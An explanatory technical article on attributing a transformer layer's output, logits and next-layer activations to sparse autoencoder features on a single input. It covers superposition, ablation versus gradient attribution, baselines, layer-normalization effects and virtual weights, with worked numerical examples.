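# Attributing a layer's output and the next layer's activations to features on a single input

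## What does it mean to say how much a feature contributed on one example?

Feature attribution calculates how much each of a neural network's internal features contributes to its computation on a particular input. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains what neural networks do by examining their weights and internal activity. A feature here is a learned direction in the space of a layer's activity, with a strength that varies by input and is usually zero. One feature may be active on Arabic script, another on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. If researchers can write a layer's activity on a sentence as a sum of such features, they may also be able to divide the layer's effects among those features. How well that works depends partly on the network's architecture and partly on what "contributed" means.

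### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector at each token position, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as two additions to the incoming vector h:

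h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between token positions. Each attention head computes an attention pattern, the weights that set how much each position reads from each earlier one, and adds the weighted mixture to the stream. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to produce its output. The entries between the two matrices are the neurons. One simple nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

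Layer normalization rescales the vector before these steps. For a fixed input, it is close to a linear map with a single scaling factor. After the last layer, a matrix turns the residual stream into logits, the model's raw scores for each possible next token.

The residual stream at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus every output added since. Because the stream is a sum, it is natural to speak of contributions. Contributions are harder to define across the nonlinear steps: the function inside the MLP, the computation of attention patterns, and the rescaling.

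### Neurons and superposition

Neurons are the obvious units for dividing up an MLP because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they activate on unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that activated on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so knowing that this neuron contributed something on a given sentence would explain little.

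A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more nearly perpendicular ones. Features that share the space interfere with one another. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that superposition helps only if each feature is active rarely enough.

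Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and it cannot be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with one neuron that is either on or off and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires on only one feature, the average prediction loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires on two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though no features are in superposition.

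Work from 2026 has partly restored the case for using neurons as units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 200 MLP neurons account for nearly all of the behaviour of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on a subject–verb agreement test, a description about as compact as that given by the learned features they compared. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, report that a neuron's strongest activations are roughly as interpretable as those of learned features, while its broader range of activations is more mixed. In late layers, over half of the feature activations they counted came from features that closely match a single neuron. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports Cammarata's proposal that much polysemanticity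 is only apparent and reflects generalization across related patterns.

### The decomposition into features

The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features. For the activation vector x at one token position, it gives

x = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + e(x)

Here b is a constant vector. The feature activation fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i on this input at this position. Each feature adds its decoder direction dᵢ, multiplied by fᵢ(x), to the reconstruction. The last term, e(x), is the reconstruction error, defined as whatever the other terms leave over, so the equation holds exactly on every input, however good the features are. Bricken and colleagues wrote the formula with an approximation sign and no error term.

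The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes the activations:

fᵢ(x) = σ(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

The vector wᵢ is the feature's encoder direction and cᵢ is a constant. The sum inside the outer brackets is the pre-activation, and σ is one of several activation rules:

- ReLU keeps positive pre-activations and sets negative ones to zero.
- JumpReLU sets pre-activations below a positive threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.
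- TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the others to zero.

Bricken and colleagues used ReLU. *Sparse but Wrong* (August 2025) treats JumpReLU and BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, as the state of the art.

Training an SAE means making the reconstruction error small while keeping few features active. In the original recipe the quantity to minimize, averaged over many activation vectors, is

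‖e(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

where λ sets the price of activity. This penalty has a side effect that matters for attribution. As Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, explain, it penalizes the size of activations as well as their number, so it pushes the SAE to underestimate how strong a feature is. A contribution calculated from such an activation will tend to be too small, with the shortfall hidden in the error term. Their JumpReLU SAEs pay a fixed price per active feature instead, and TopK SAEs need no such penalty at all.

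The activation fᵢ(x) has no fixed scale on its own. Doubling a feature's decoder direction dᵢ and halving its activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so researchers often fix the length of decoder directions at one. This rescaling doesn't change the product fᵢ(x) dᵢ, which is the starting point for every calculation of a contribution. Training uses no information about what later layers do with x, so researchers have to test whether a feature has a sensible effect downstream.

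In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to 35% of the variance could therefore be in e(x), which is not attributed to any feature.

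### The claim of 2023

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained their SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. They argued that a decomposition is useful for interpreting a network if it meets three conditions. First, people can describe when each feature is active, in terms that hold up on varied data. Second, people can describe how changing the feature affects later layers, and this description fits with the first. Third, the features explain a large share of what the MLP layer does, as measured by the model's prediction loss.

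They then listed six things such a decomposition would make possible. The first was determining a feature's contribution to the layer's output, and to the next layer's activations, "on a specific example". Others included monitoring a network for a particular feature and changing the network's behaviour predictably by changing feature values.

Their experiments supported part of this. When they replaced the MLP's activations with the reconstruction from a 4,096-feature SAE, the model kept 79% of the layer's improvement in loss. With a 131,072-feature SAE, it kept 94.5%. They advised treating both figures with caution because they expected a long tail of further features to account for the rest. The model also had only one layer, so its features acted on the logits almost linearly, with only layer normalization in between. The claim about the next layer's activations was therefore a forecast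 about larger models.

### One input or all inputs

A feature's contribution on a specific example depends on the input as well as the model, so it is different from the feature's effect in general. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a model of two investments, in which the capital after ten years is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. Per dollar, the second is almost ten times as effective. But if someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, $105,000 of the final $115,000 comes from the first and $10,000 from the second.

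The literature has no settled names for the coefficient and the contribution. Ancona and colleagues call the coefficient a "local" attribution and the contribution a "global" one. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) uses these terms the other way round.

Bricken and colleagues measured a feature's effect both in general and on particular passages. Their general measure, the feature's logit weights, comes almost entirely from the model's weights and shows which next tokens the feature tends to make more likely when it is active. For a feature that fires on Arabic script, these were largely Arabic characters. But logit weights can overstate a feature's role in actual text. The activation may be too small to matter, or the feature may only be active where other features have already made those tokens extremely unlikely. The researchers therefore also removed the feature on particular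 passages and ran the rest of the model again. In one short passage, this made the predictions of Arabic tokens worse and the prediction of a full stop better.

In larger models, too, contributions change with the question. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and measured which features favoured "Sacramento" over "Albany". Features for California and Los Angeles were among the five whose removal had the largest effects. When the sentence was about the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, removing those two had little effect. High activation was a poor guide to importance. Only three of the ten most active features on the first prompt were among the ten with the largest effects, and the California feature ranked 97th by activation. The researchers described the example as somewhat cherry-picked.

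### Three meanings of "contribution"

Even on a single input, "contribution" can mean three things. Let F(x) be a later quantity that depends on x, such as a logit or the activation of a neuron in the next layer.

In the simplest sense, a feature's contribution is the amount it adds to a sum. Feature i adds fᵢ(x) dᵢ to x. If a later quantity is a weighted sum of the entries of x, with weights v, then the feature adds fᵢ(x) (v · dᵢ) to that quantity.

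Another meaning is what would change if the feature were absent:

F(x) − F(x − fᵢ(x) dᵢ)

This is ablation. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applies the formula directly, subtracting the feature's vector from the residual stream and then continuing the forward pass.

The last meaning is the effect of a small change in the feature, given by the slope of F with respect to the feature's activation. Researchers usually multiply this slope by the activation to get a gradient attribution, fᵢ(x) dᵢ · ∇F(x), which is a first-order estimate of the ablation effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, recommends treating features with high scores as candidates to check by ablation.

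If everything downstream is linear, so that F(x) = v · x plus a constant, the slope is v · dᵢ everywhere and all three calculations give fᵢ(x) (v · dᵢ). Ancona and colleagues proved a similar result for attribution to a network's inputs. For the methods they studied, which include removal and slope times input, the attributions of every set of inputs add up to the effect of removing that set if and only if the model behaves linearly. When it does, all the methods give the same numbers.

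The step from MLP neurons to the layer's output is a single matrix multiplication plus a constant, so there the three meanings agree. They can separate at the next layer's neurons. Suppose a feature supplies 3 units to the pre-activation of a later ReLU neuron, and everything else supplies the amount in the first column:

| Everything else supplies | Neuron's output | Feature adds to the pre-activation | Output lost on removal | Activation times slope |
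|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| −1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| −4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the neuron's input sum stays above zero with or without the feature, so the three measures match. In the second, removing the feature pushes the sum below zero, so ReLU makes the output fall by one unit less than the sum. In the third, the feature still adds 3 units to the sum, but the neuron outputs zero with or without it.

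The last two columns differ because, in general, the two measures use different slopes. Ancona and colleagues show that the effect of removing a feature equals its activation times the average slope between zero and that activation, whereas gradient attribution uses only the slope at the actual activation. Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between the two measures on their example prompts, and eight of the ten features with the highest gradient attribution for "Sacramento" were also among the ten whose removal had the largest effects.

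Removal effects also need not sum to the neuron's output. If two features each supply 3 units to the neuron and everything else supplies −4, the output is 2. Removing either feature alone brings the output to zero, so each has an effect of 2, and together they seem to account for 4, twice the actual output.

Removing a feature also requires choosing a value to replace its activation. Templeton and colleagues set a feature to zero at one token position, while Bricken and colleagues did so across a whole passage. Others use the feature's average activation over a dataset because setting it to zero can put the network in a state it does not normally reach, as Arora and colleagues note. A feature that is always moderately active may have a large effect measured against zero and almost none measured against its average.

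None of the three meanings is the same as correlation, although researchers often select features by how closely their activity tracks a behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example, selected after the main analysis, in which Google's Gemma 2 9B continued "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that a statistical ranking put first barely changed the probability, even though it changed the layer's activations four times as much as removing the feature ranked 23rd. Removing the 23rd feature raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been making the answer less likely on this sentence.

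## How much does a feature add to its own layer's output and to the logits?

Within its own layer, a feature's contribution is exact, because the calculation involves only addition and at most one matrix multiplication. The decomposition writes the activation vector x as a sum, so feature i adds fᵢ(x) dᵢ to x. If researchers trained the SAE on the layer's output, this vector is already the contribution. If they trained it on the MLP's hidden neurons, as Bricken and colleagues did, the vector still has to pass through the MLP's second matrix, W_down. With vectors written as rows:

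output = x W_down = b W_down + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ W_down + e(x) W_down

Feature i therefore adds fᵢ(x) dᵢ W_down to the output. The bias and the reconstruction error also contribute, and without them the feature contributions generally don't add up to the true output. If the MLP has its own output bias, that adds another constant term.

Two features with equal activations and decoder directions of equal length can make very different contributions to the layer's output, because multiplying by W_down can leave one direction much shorter than the other. In the model of Bricken and colleagues, W_down maps 512 neurons to a residual stream of 128 entries, so at least 384 of the 512 dimensions of neuron space have no effect on the output.

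The formula is additive in the feature activations on one input, but this doesn't make the layer linear in its input, because the activations come from nonlinear steps. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a research note, makes the same distinction for the residual stream, explaining that its updates are additive, which is a weaker property than linearity.

### A worked example

Suppose a layer's output has two entries and an SAE trained on that output has three features. On one input, the true output is (5.6, 3.9).

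| Term | Activation | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | | | (0.5, 0) |
| Feature 1 | 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Feature 2 | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Feature 3 | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | (3, 4) |
| Reconstruction error | | | (0.1, −0.1) |
| True output | | | (5.6, 3.9) |

The bias and features add up to (5.5, 4), and the error is the rest of the layer's output. In real models the error can be much larger than it is here.

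Feature 2 contributes nothing, even though its direction exactly matches the output's second entry, which is 3.9. The encoder left feature 2 inactive and gave feature 3 an activation of 5, so feature 3 accounts for all of the second entry except the error. Activations of 5, 4 and 0 would have produced the same reconstruction with different contributions, so the calculated contributions are exact only for the activations the encoder produced.

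### Percentages of an output

It is tempting to turn these vectors into percentages, but the answer depends on the measure:

| Measure | Feature 1 | Feature 3 | Bias and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of summed feature activations | 28.6% | 71.4% | not counted |
| Share of the output's first entry | 35.7% | 53.6% | 10.7% |
| Share of the output's second entry | 0% | 102.6% | −2.6% |
| Share along the output's own direction | 24.0% | 69.6% | 6.4% |
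| Squared length lost on removal, from the features' sum | 39.0% | 90.2% | not counted |

The last row adds up to more than 100% because features 1 and 3 point in partly the same direction. Their contributions sum to (5, 4), which has a squared length of 41. The two contributions have squared lengths of 4 and 25, which add up to 29. The other 12 comes from their overlap, and removing either feature removes all of it, so the row counts it twice. If the directions were perpendicular, the overlap would be zero and the shares would add up to 100%. In an SAE with more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be perpendicular.

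*Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* reports that, on the second half of the word "Anger", an SAE's most active feature clearly identified anger and supplied 16% of the summed feature activations. That figure measures how activation was divided among the SAE's features, and it could differ a good deal from the feature's share of any particular logit.

Contributions can also cancel. To build the vector (10, 0), an SAE could use one feature with direction (1, 0) and activation 10, or two features with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with activation 6.25. The two features contribute (5, 3.75) and (5, −3.75), so their second entries cancel. Removing the first feature leaves (5, −3.75), whose second entry is −3.75 instead of the original 0.

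*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found evidence in real language models that a large removal effect does not mean a feature carries an important signal of its own. A few token positions have extremely large values in a few dimensions, so a single direction held 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers studied. Standard TopK SAEs rebuilt that direction from dozens of partly aligned features, whose contributions outside the direction cancelled each other. For the 50 features whose removal did the most damage, removing only the part of each contribution outside the dominant direction reproduced 88–100% of the average damage in four models. Most of the damage therefore came from breaking the cancellation.

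The dominant direction also distorts the percentage of variance explained. One of their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

### Zero and average baselines

A contribution of fᵢ(x) dᵢ compares the feature's activation with zero. Researchers can instead compare it with the feature's average activation over a dataset, f̄ᵢ, which gives a contribution of (fᵢ(x) − f̄ᵢ) dᵢ. Suppose the three features in the example have averages of 2, 0.5 and 4:

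| Feature | Activation | Average | Contribution against zero | Contribution against average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | (0, 0) | (0, −0.5) |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) |

Both columns are exact decompositions, but of different quantities. With a zero baseline, the contributions add up to (5, 4), the reconstruction minus the bias. With an average baseline, they add up to (0.6, 0.3), the reconstruction minus the average reconstruction. Feature 1 then contributes nothing because its activation equals its average. Feature 2 is inactive but still has a contribution, because its activation is below its average.

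The zero baseline suits questions about what makes up the output, and the average baseline those about what sets this input apart. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes replacing a neuron's activation with its average as removing the neuron's information about the context while keeping its average contribution.

At the zero baseline, where every feature is zero, the reconstruction equals the bias b. Bricken and colleagues initialized b to the geometric median of the data, a kind of typical activation vector, before training. Their feature contributions are therefore changes relative to this learned bias.

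The choice of replacement value can change which features seem important. Delisle and Tan also ranked features of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, by replacing each feature's activation with random draws from that feature's range. When they did this at every token, only 4% of the top 50 features had a close match in a separately trained SAE. When they replaced the activation only where the feature was already active, and only with nonzero values, 83% did, so the two rankings must have selected largely different features.

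### From the layer's output to the logits

In a one-layer transformer, nothing follows the MLP except the final layer normalization and the unembedding, the matrix that produces the logits. (In deeper models, a feature also affects the logits through the layers in between.) Bricken and colleagues followed this path and multiplied the matrices along it to get a feature's logit weights:

vᵢ = dᵢ W_down π L W_unembed

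The projection π subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, as layer normalization does. The diagonal matrix L approximates layer normalization's rescaling, and W_unembed converts the result into one number for each token in the vocabulary. On input x, feature i adds approximately fᵢ(x) vᵢₖ to the logit of token k.

Only differences between logits affect the model's probabilities. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing. The researchers therefore shifted each feature's logit weights to make their median zero. A positive weight means that the feature favours a token more than it favours the median token.

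Contributions that add up in logits don't add up in probabilities. Adding 2 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 7.4, which raises a probability of 50% to 88% but one of 0.01% to only 0.07%. *IG-Lens* (2026) divides the probability change exactly among layers by adding up gradients along a path that includes the softmax.

Guo and colleagues proved that a feature's average attribution under ablation over many inputs equals a term based on its mean activation plus a covariance that can be positive or negative. A similar covariance term appears whenever the activation and the slope of the outcome vary together, so multiplying a feature's average activation by its average slope may not give its average contribution.

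### Layer normalization

The approximate part of the logit weights is the rescaling. For a residual stream vector r with mean μ and standard deviation σ, layer normalization computes

LN(r) = γ ⊙ (r − μ)/σ + β

where γ and β are learned constants and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by γ are linear steps. Dividing by σ is not, because σ depends on the whole vector, including the feature's own contribution.

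*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) avoids this problem on a single input by treating the standard deviation as a constant, fixed at its actual value on that input. The normalization is then linear in r and still gives the same result on that input, so the contributions of all the terms, including biases and errors, add up exactly to the model's real logits.

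The same contributions can still differ from the effect of removing the feature. Suppose a simplified normalization divides a vector by its length, so a stream of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). If a feature supplied the (3, 0) part, then with the scale fixed it adds 0.6 to the first entry and nothing to the second. Without the feature, the stream is (0, 4), which becomes (0, 1). The second entry rises from 0.8 to 1, so the feature had been lowering it by 0.2 by making the vector longer.

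Baroni and colleagues measured the size of this discrepancy in GPT-2 Small. For each attention head's output c, they compared two quantities, where LN_fixed uses the scale from the original run:

Direct effect = LN(r) W_unembed − LN(r − c) W_unembed

Fixed-scale estimate = LN_fixed(c) W_unembed

Over 1,000 text sequences, the estimate for the correct next token was off by 49% of the average size of the true effect (95% confidence interval 30–66%). In a version of the model that they fine-tuned with a constant in place of the standard deviation, the discrepancy was zero. They tested attention heads, and a single SAE feature may change the scale less than a whole head does, which would make its error smaller.

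Some components affect the logits mainly through the normalization scale. Three neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 Medium have large output weights but add almost the same amount to every logit. Softmax ignores a uniform shift, so these neurons would seem to do very little judging by their logit weights. Replacing any of them with its average activation still made the model's predictions worse. This effect disappeared in the version of the model without normalization.

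### When logit weights overstate a feature's use

As described earlier, logit weights can exaggerate the model's use of a feature if the feature's effect is too small to matter or if other features have already made the same tokens extremely unlikely. Bricken and colleagues listed a third possible reason, which is that the linear approximation to layer normalization might be poor.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, derived a formula that shows how strongly the competition from other features matters. Suppose a feature adds c to the logit of a token that has probability p. Removing that one contribution changes the prediction loss by

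log(1 − p(1 − e⁻ᶜ))

plus c if the token is the one that actually comes next. Take c = 2 and a token that does not come next. If its probability is 50%, removing the contribution lowers the loss by 0.57. If its probability is 0.01%, the loss falls by only 0.00009. The contribution to the logit is the same in both cases, but in the second it hardly affects the prediction.

Bricken and colleagues used two checks to find out whether logit weights reflected real effects. In one, they ablated a feature across a whole passage, leaving the other features and the reconstruction error in place. This check uses the real activations, normalization and competition from other features, so it tests for all three problems at once on the chosen passages.

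In the other check, they held a feature at a high value while the model generated text. This shows the feature's effect when it is strong, which may be larger than its effect on ordinary text. For the features they examined, both checks agreed with the logit weights, and they concluded that the three problems did not arise in practice. They acknowledged picking those features for being easy to analyse.

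### The Arabic-script feature

The paper's most detailed case is A/1/3450, which is feature 3,450 in the first SAE it discusses in detail on transformer A. The feature activates on text in Arabic script, including Farsi and Urdu. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. This share rises with the activation, from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. Since the feature's contribution to the logits is proportional to its activation, tokens outside Arabic script account for less of its total effect than their 19% share of active tokens suggests.

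A/1/3450's contribution is only part of what the layer does with Arabic text, because the feature does not activate on all of it. In a random sample, it missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic-script feature was active at exactly those places. The model's tokenizer also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens. A/1/3450 typically activates on the second, and a different feature activates on the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between A/1/3450's activity and a statistical measure of Arabic script was 0.74.

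Most of the feature's logit weights are close to zero. A much smaller cluster, with large positive weights, consists of Arabic characters and the partial tokens that help make them up.

The results of ablating the feature were consistent with these weights. In the displayed passages, ablation made the model worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens, both where the feature's activation was high and where it was about half as high, with larger effects where the activation was larger. The only tokens that became more likely without the feature were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts.

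In the generation test, the researchers prompted the model with the numbers 1 to 10, separated by commas, and then set A/1/3450 to its highest observed value. The model produced text consistent with the interpretation of A/1/3450 as an Arabic script feature.

### Interference in the logit weights

Few of the weights in the large cluster around zero are exactly zero. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note, attributes these small weights to superposition. Thousands of features must pass through 512 neurons and then a smaller residual stream before the unembedding expands the result to the whole vocabulary. The features share dimensions, so each one picks up small connections to unrelated tokens, which the note calls interference weights.

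A comparison of two separately trained models fits this account. In a second transformer, Bricken and colleagues found an Arabic-script feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of A/1/3450, but the correlation between their logit weights was only 0.23. Both features raised the logits of Arabic tokens, but their weights on the rest of the vocabulary looked almost like random noise. In a more extreme pair, both features activated on abbreviations of a journal's name and predicted the full stop that follows. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights were negatively correlated.

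Interference weights can be large, so the size of a feature's logit weight can be misleading. Turner and colleagues showed this in a one-layer transformer with no layer normalization, where contributions to the logits are exact products of weights and activations, plus a separate error term. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a sparse network trained to produce the layer's output from its input. One transcoder feature activates mainly on the ends of French and other European words, yet its largest logit weights are on Arabic-script tokens. These weights either had almost no effect on the model's predictions or made them worse. By contrast, a feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on a Chinese full stop and on partial tokens for Chinese characters, and these weights did improve predictions.

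In the same model, a token can have the highest total score without ranking first in any single contribution. After the token "IN" in ACETYLCHOLINE, the correct next token is "E". The current token's direct path to the logits contributes most to "Mrs", attention to "ely" and the MLP to "ATION". The model predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that all three score fairly highly. A list of the tokens that a feature promotes most strongly could miss its contribution to a token like "E".

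*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) includes a control in its ablation tests that the 2023 work lacked. It compares features whose weights suggest a clear meaning with control features that have none. The two are matched for the length of their decoder directions and are active at the same position in the same prompt. Removing a meaningful feature changed the distribution of next-token predictions by a median KL divergence of 0.02–0.38, depending on the layer, compared with 0.0001–0.005 for the controls. However, each prompt was the one on which the meaningful feature was most active, so its activation may have been higher than the control's. Part of the gap could therefore reflect the size of the vector removed.

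In a one-layer model with a fixed scale, a feature always pushes the logits in the same direction, and only the strength of the push varies with the input. In other models, the direction can vary too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. They found that a feature can have a clear meaning and a real effect even when the direction of that effect changes between contexts.

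### Why a given neuron fired

A list of active features and their logit weights can explain what the MLP did to the prediction, but it is much less useful for explaining why a particular neuron was active. The decomposition does apply to each neuron separately, since the activation of neuron n is the bias for that neuron, plus each feature's activation times the nth entry of its decoder direction, plus the error. But the terms may come from many apparently unrelated features, so the sum can be exact and still be hard to interpret.

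The decoder direction of A/1/3450, for example, has entries with a magnitude of at least 0.1 for 27 neurons, and the three largest by magnitude are negative. The neuron whose activity most closely tracks the feature activates on a mixture of non-English languages. In comments published with Bricken and colleagues' paper, Neel Nanda reported a similar pattern in another one-layer model. There, 4% of the decoder directions could each be largely accounted for by a single neuron and another 4% by two to ten neurons, while the remaining 92% were spread over many neurons.

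The sum builds neuron activations from features, but the model computes those activations first, from the layer's input, and the SAE then breaks them down into features. Saying that the Arabic feature added 0.5 to a neuron therefore describes part of the neuron's activation without identifying what in the input produced it.

This gap may not matter for many purposes. The rest of the network receives only the MLP's output, so any pattern of neuron activity that W_down discards has no effect on the prediction. On this view, the layer's output is more natural to decompose than its neurons, because an SAE trained on neurons also has to reconstruct the activity that W_down discards.

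## How does a feature's output reach the next layer?

A feature s affects the next layer by adding its contribution, fₛ dₛ, to the residual stream, which is that layer's input. (For an SAE trained on MLP neurons, dₛ here is the decoder direction multiplied by W_down.) Each neuron in the next MLP computes the dot product of the stream with its input weight vector. A transcoder feature does the same with its encoder direction, so the same formula applies to both neurons and transcoder features.

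### Virtual weights

Leaving layer normalization aside at first, a neuron or feature t that reads the stream r has the pre-activation

hₜ = eₜ · r + bₜ

where eₜ is the reader's input weights or encoder direction and bₜ is its bias. (The reconstruction error e(x) is a different quantity.) Because the stream is a sum, the dot product splits into one term for each part of the stream. The term for feature s is

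fₛ (dₛ · eₜ)

The product dₛ · eₜ is the virtual weight from feature s to feature t. No single matrix in the model contains it, but it works like an ordinary weight between two neurons. Feature s pushes feature t towards activating if the weight is positive and away from activating if it is negative.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, derived this formula for pairs of transcoder features. They stressed that one factor, the activation, depends on the input, while the other, the virtual weight, is fixed after training. For example, an experiment on one sentence might show that a feature for Polish surnames helped to activate a later feature. It would not show whether a feature for English surnames would do the same on another sentence, but the virtual weights give a first indication. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) applies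 the same split to vision transformers, using activations to explain single images and weights to map general connections between concepts.

Token embeddings also have virtual weights, since they enter the stream as vectors too. Dunefsky and colleagues found that one transcoder feature in the first MLP of GPT-2 Small had its highest weights on word pieces such as "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it responds to Polish and similar surnames.

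The formula applies only when the reader takes its input directly from the residual stream. It doesn't apply to a feature from an SAE trained on the next MLP's output, because that MLP's neurons are between the two features. The neurons' slopes change with the input, so no fixed number connects the two features.

### The worked example, continued

The layer in the earlier example had the output (5.6, 3.9). Suppose this output is the whole stream and a neuron in the next layer reads it with e = (0.8, −0.6) and a bias of −1.0.

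| Term | Activation | Virtual weight | Contribution to the pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer's bias | | | 0.4 |
| Feature 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Feature 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reconstruction error | | | 0.14 |
| Neuron's own bias | | | −1.0 |
| Pre-activation | | | 1.14 |

Feature 3 is the most active feature and made the largest contribution, (3, 4), to the layer's output. But it contributes nothing to this neuron, because 3 × 0.8 + 4 × (−0.6) = 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. A different neuron in the next layer could depend almost entirely on feature 3.

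The reconstruction error, by contrast, is only 2% as long as the output, but it supplies 0.14 of a pre-activation of 1.14, or 12%, because it happens to point in nearly the same direction as e. A small error in the layer's output can therefore cause a considerable error in a particular pre-activation in the next layer.

Removing feature 1 lowers the pre-activation by 1.6, from 1.14 to −0.46. ReLU turns −0.46 into 0, so the neuron's activation falls by only 1.14. The contribution of 1.6 is exact for the pre-activation but is larger than the change in the activation. Some features in real models also cross their thresholds in this way.

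With the average baseline from the earlier example, feature 1 contributes nothing and the inactive feature 2 contributes (0 − 0.5) × (−0.6) = 0.3. The neuron's pre-activation is higher than usual because feature 2, which normally lowers it, is inactive.

### Holding the normalization scale fixed

In most transformers, layer normalization rescales the stream before the neuron reads it. Researchers can fold its linear steps into eₜ, which leaves only the division by the standard deviation σ. The contribution becomes

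fₛ (dₛ · eₜ) / σ

On one input, σ is the same for every feature at that position, so it doesn't affect which features contribute most to a given reader. But it affects how large their contributions are compared with the reader's own bias, and what happens when a feature is absent.

In the example, feature 3 contributes nothing to the neuron's input when the scale is held fixed, yet removing it more than doubles that input. As before, a simplified normalization divides the stream by its length. The stream (5.6, 3.9) has length 6.82, so the neuron's summed input, before its own bias, is 2.14 / 6.82 = 0.31. Without feature 3, the stream is (2.6, −0.1), with length 2.60. The dot product is still 2.14, because feature 3 added nothing to it, but dividing by the smaller length makes every other term larger, so the summed input rises to 2.14 / 2.60 = 0.82.

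The two results are much closer for feature 1. With the scale held fixed, its contribution is 1.6 / 6.82 = 0.23, and removing it lowers the summed input by 0.21. In a real model, one feature usually supplies a smaller part of the stream than either feature does here, so removing it should change the scale less.

Researchers hold the scale fixed in more than one way. Dunefsky and colleagues estimated a constant by comparing the vector's length before and after normalization. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) kept the normalization denominators from the original run on the prompt they were studying. When they later compared the changes predicted by their rewritten model with those in the original model, the predicted sizes were much less reliable than the predicted directions. They suspect that the fixed denominators are the cause.

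The scale also explains why a feature's direct influence can fade with depth. Ameisen and colleagues note that the stream's length grows exponentially from layer to layer in many models, including the 18-layer research model they studied. If the stream's scale doubles between two readers with the same virtual weight from a feature, the feature contributes half as much to the later one. One conjecture is that models use this growth to make room for new information, since later layers can outweigh an old signal without subtracting it. Later layers must then amplify any signal that has to last.

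### Through attention to other positions

The next layer's attention comes before its MLP, so a feature can also reach the MLP's neurons through attention. Before an attention head adds up the vectors it reads from earlier positions, it multiplies each one by a matrix, W_OV, which combines the head's value and output matrices. W_OV determines what the head copies from a position, and the attention pattern determines how much.

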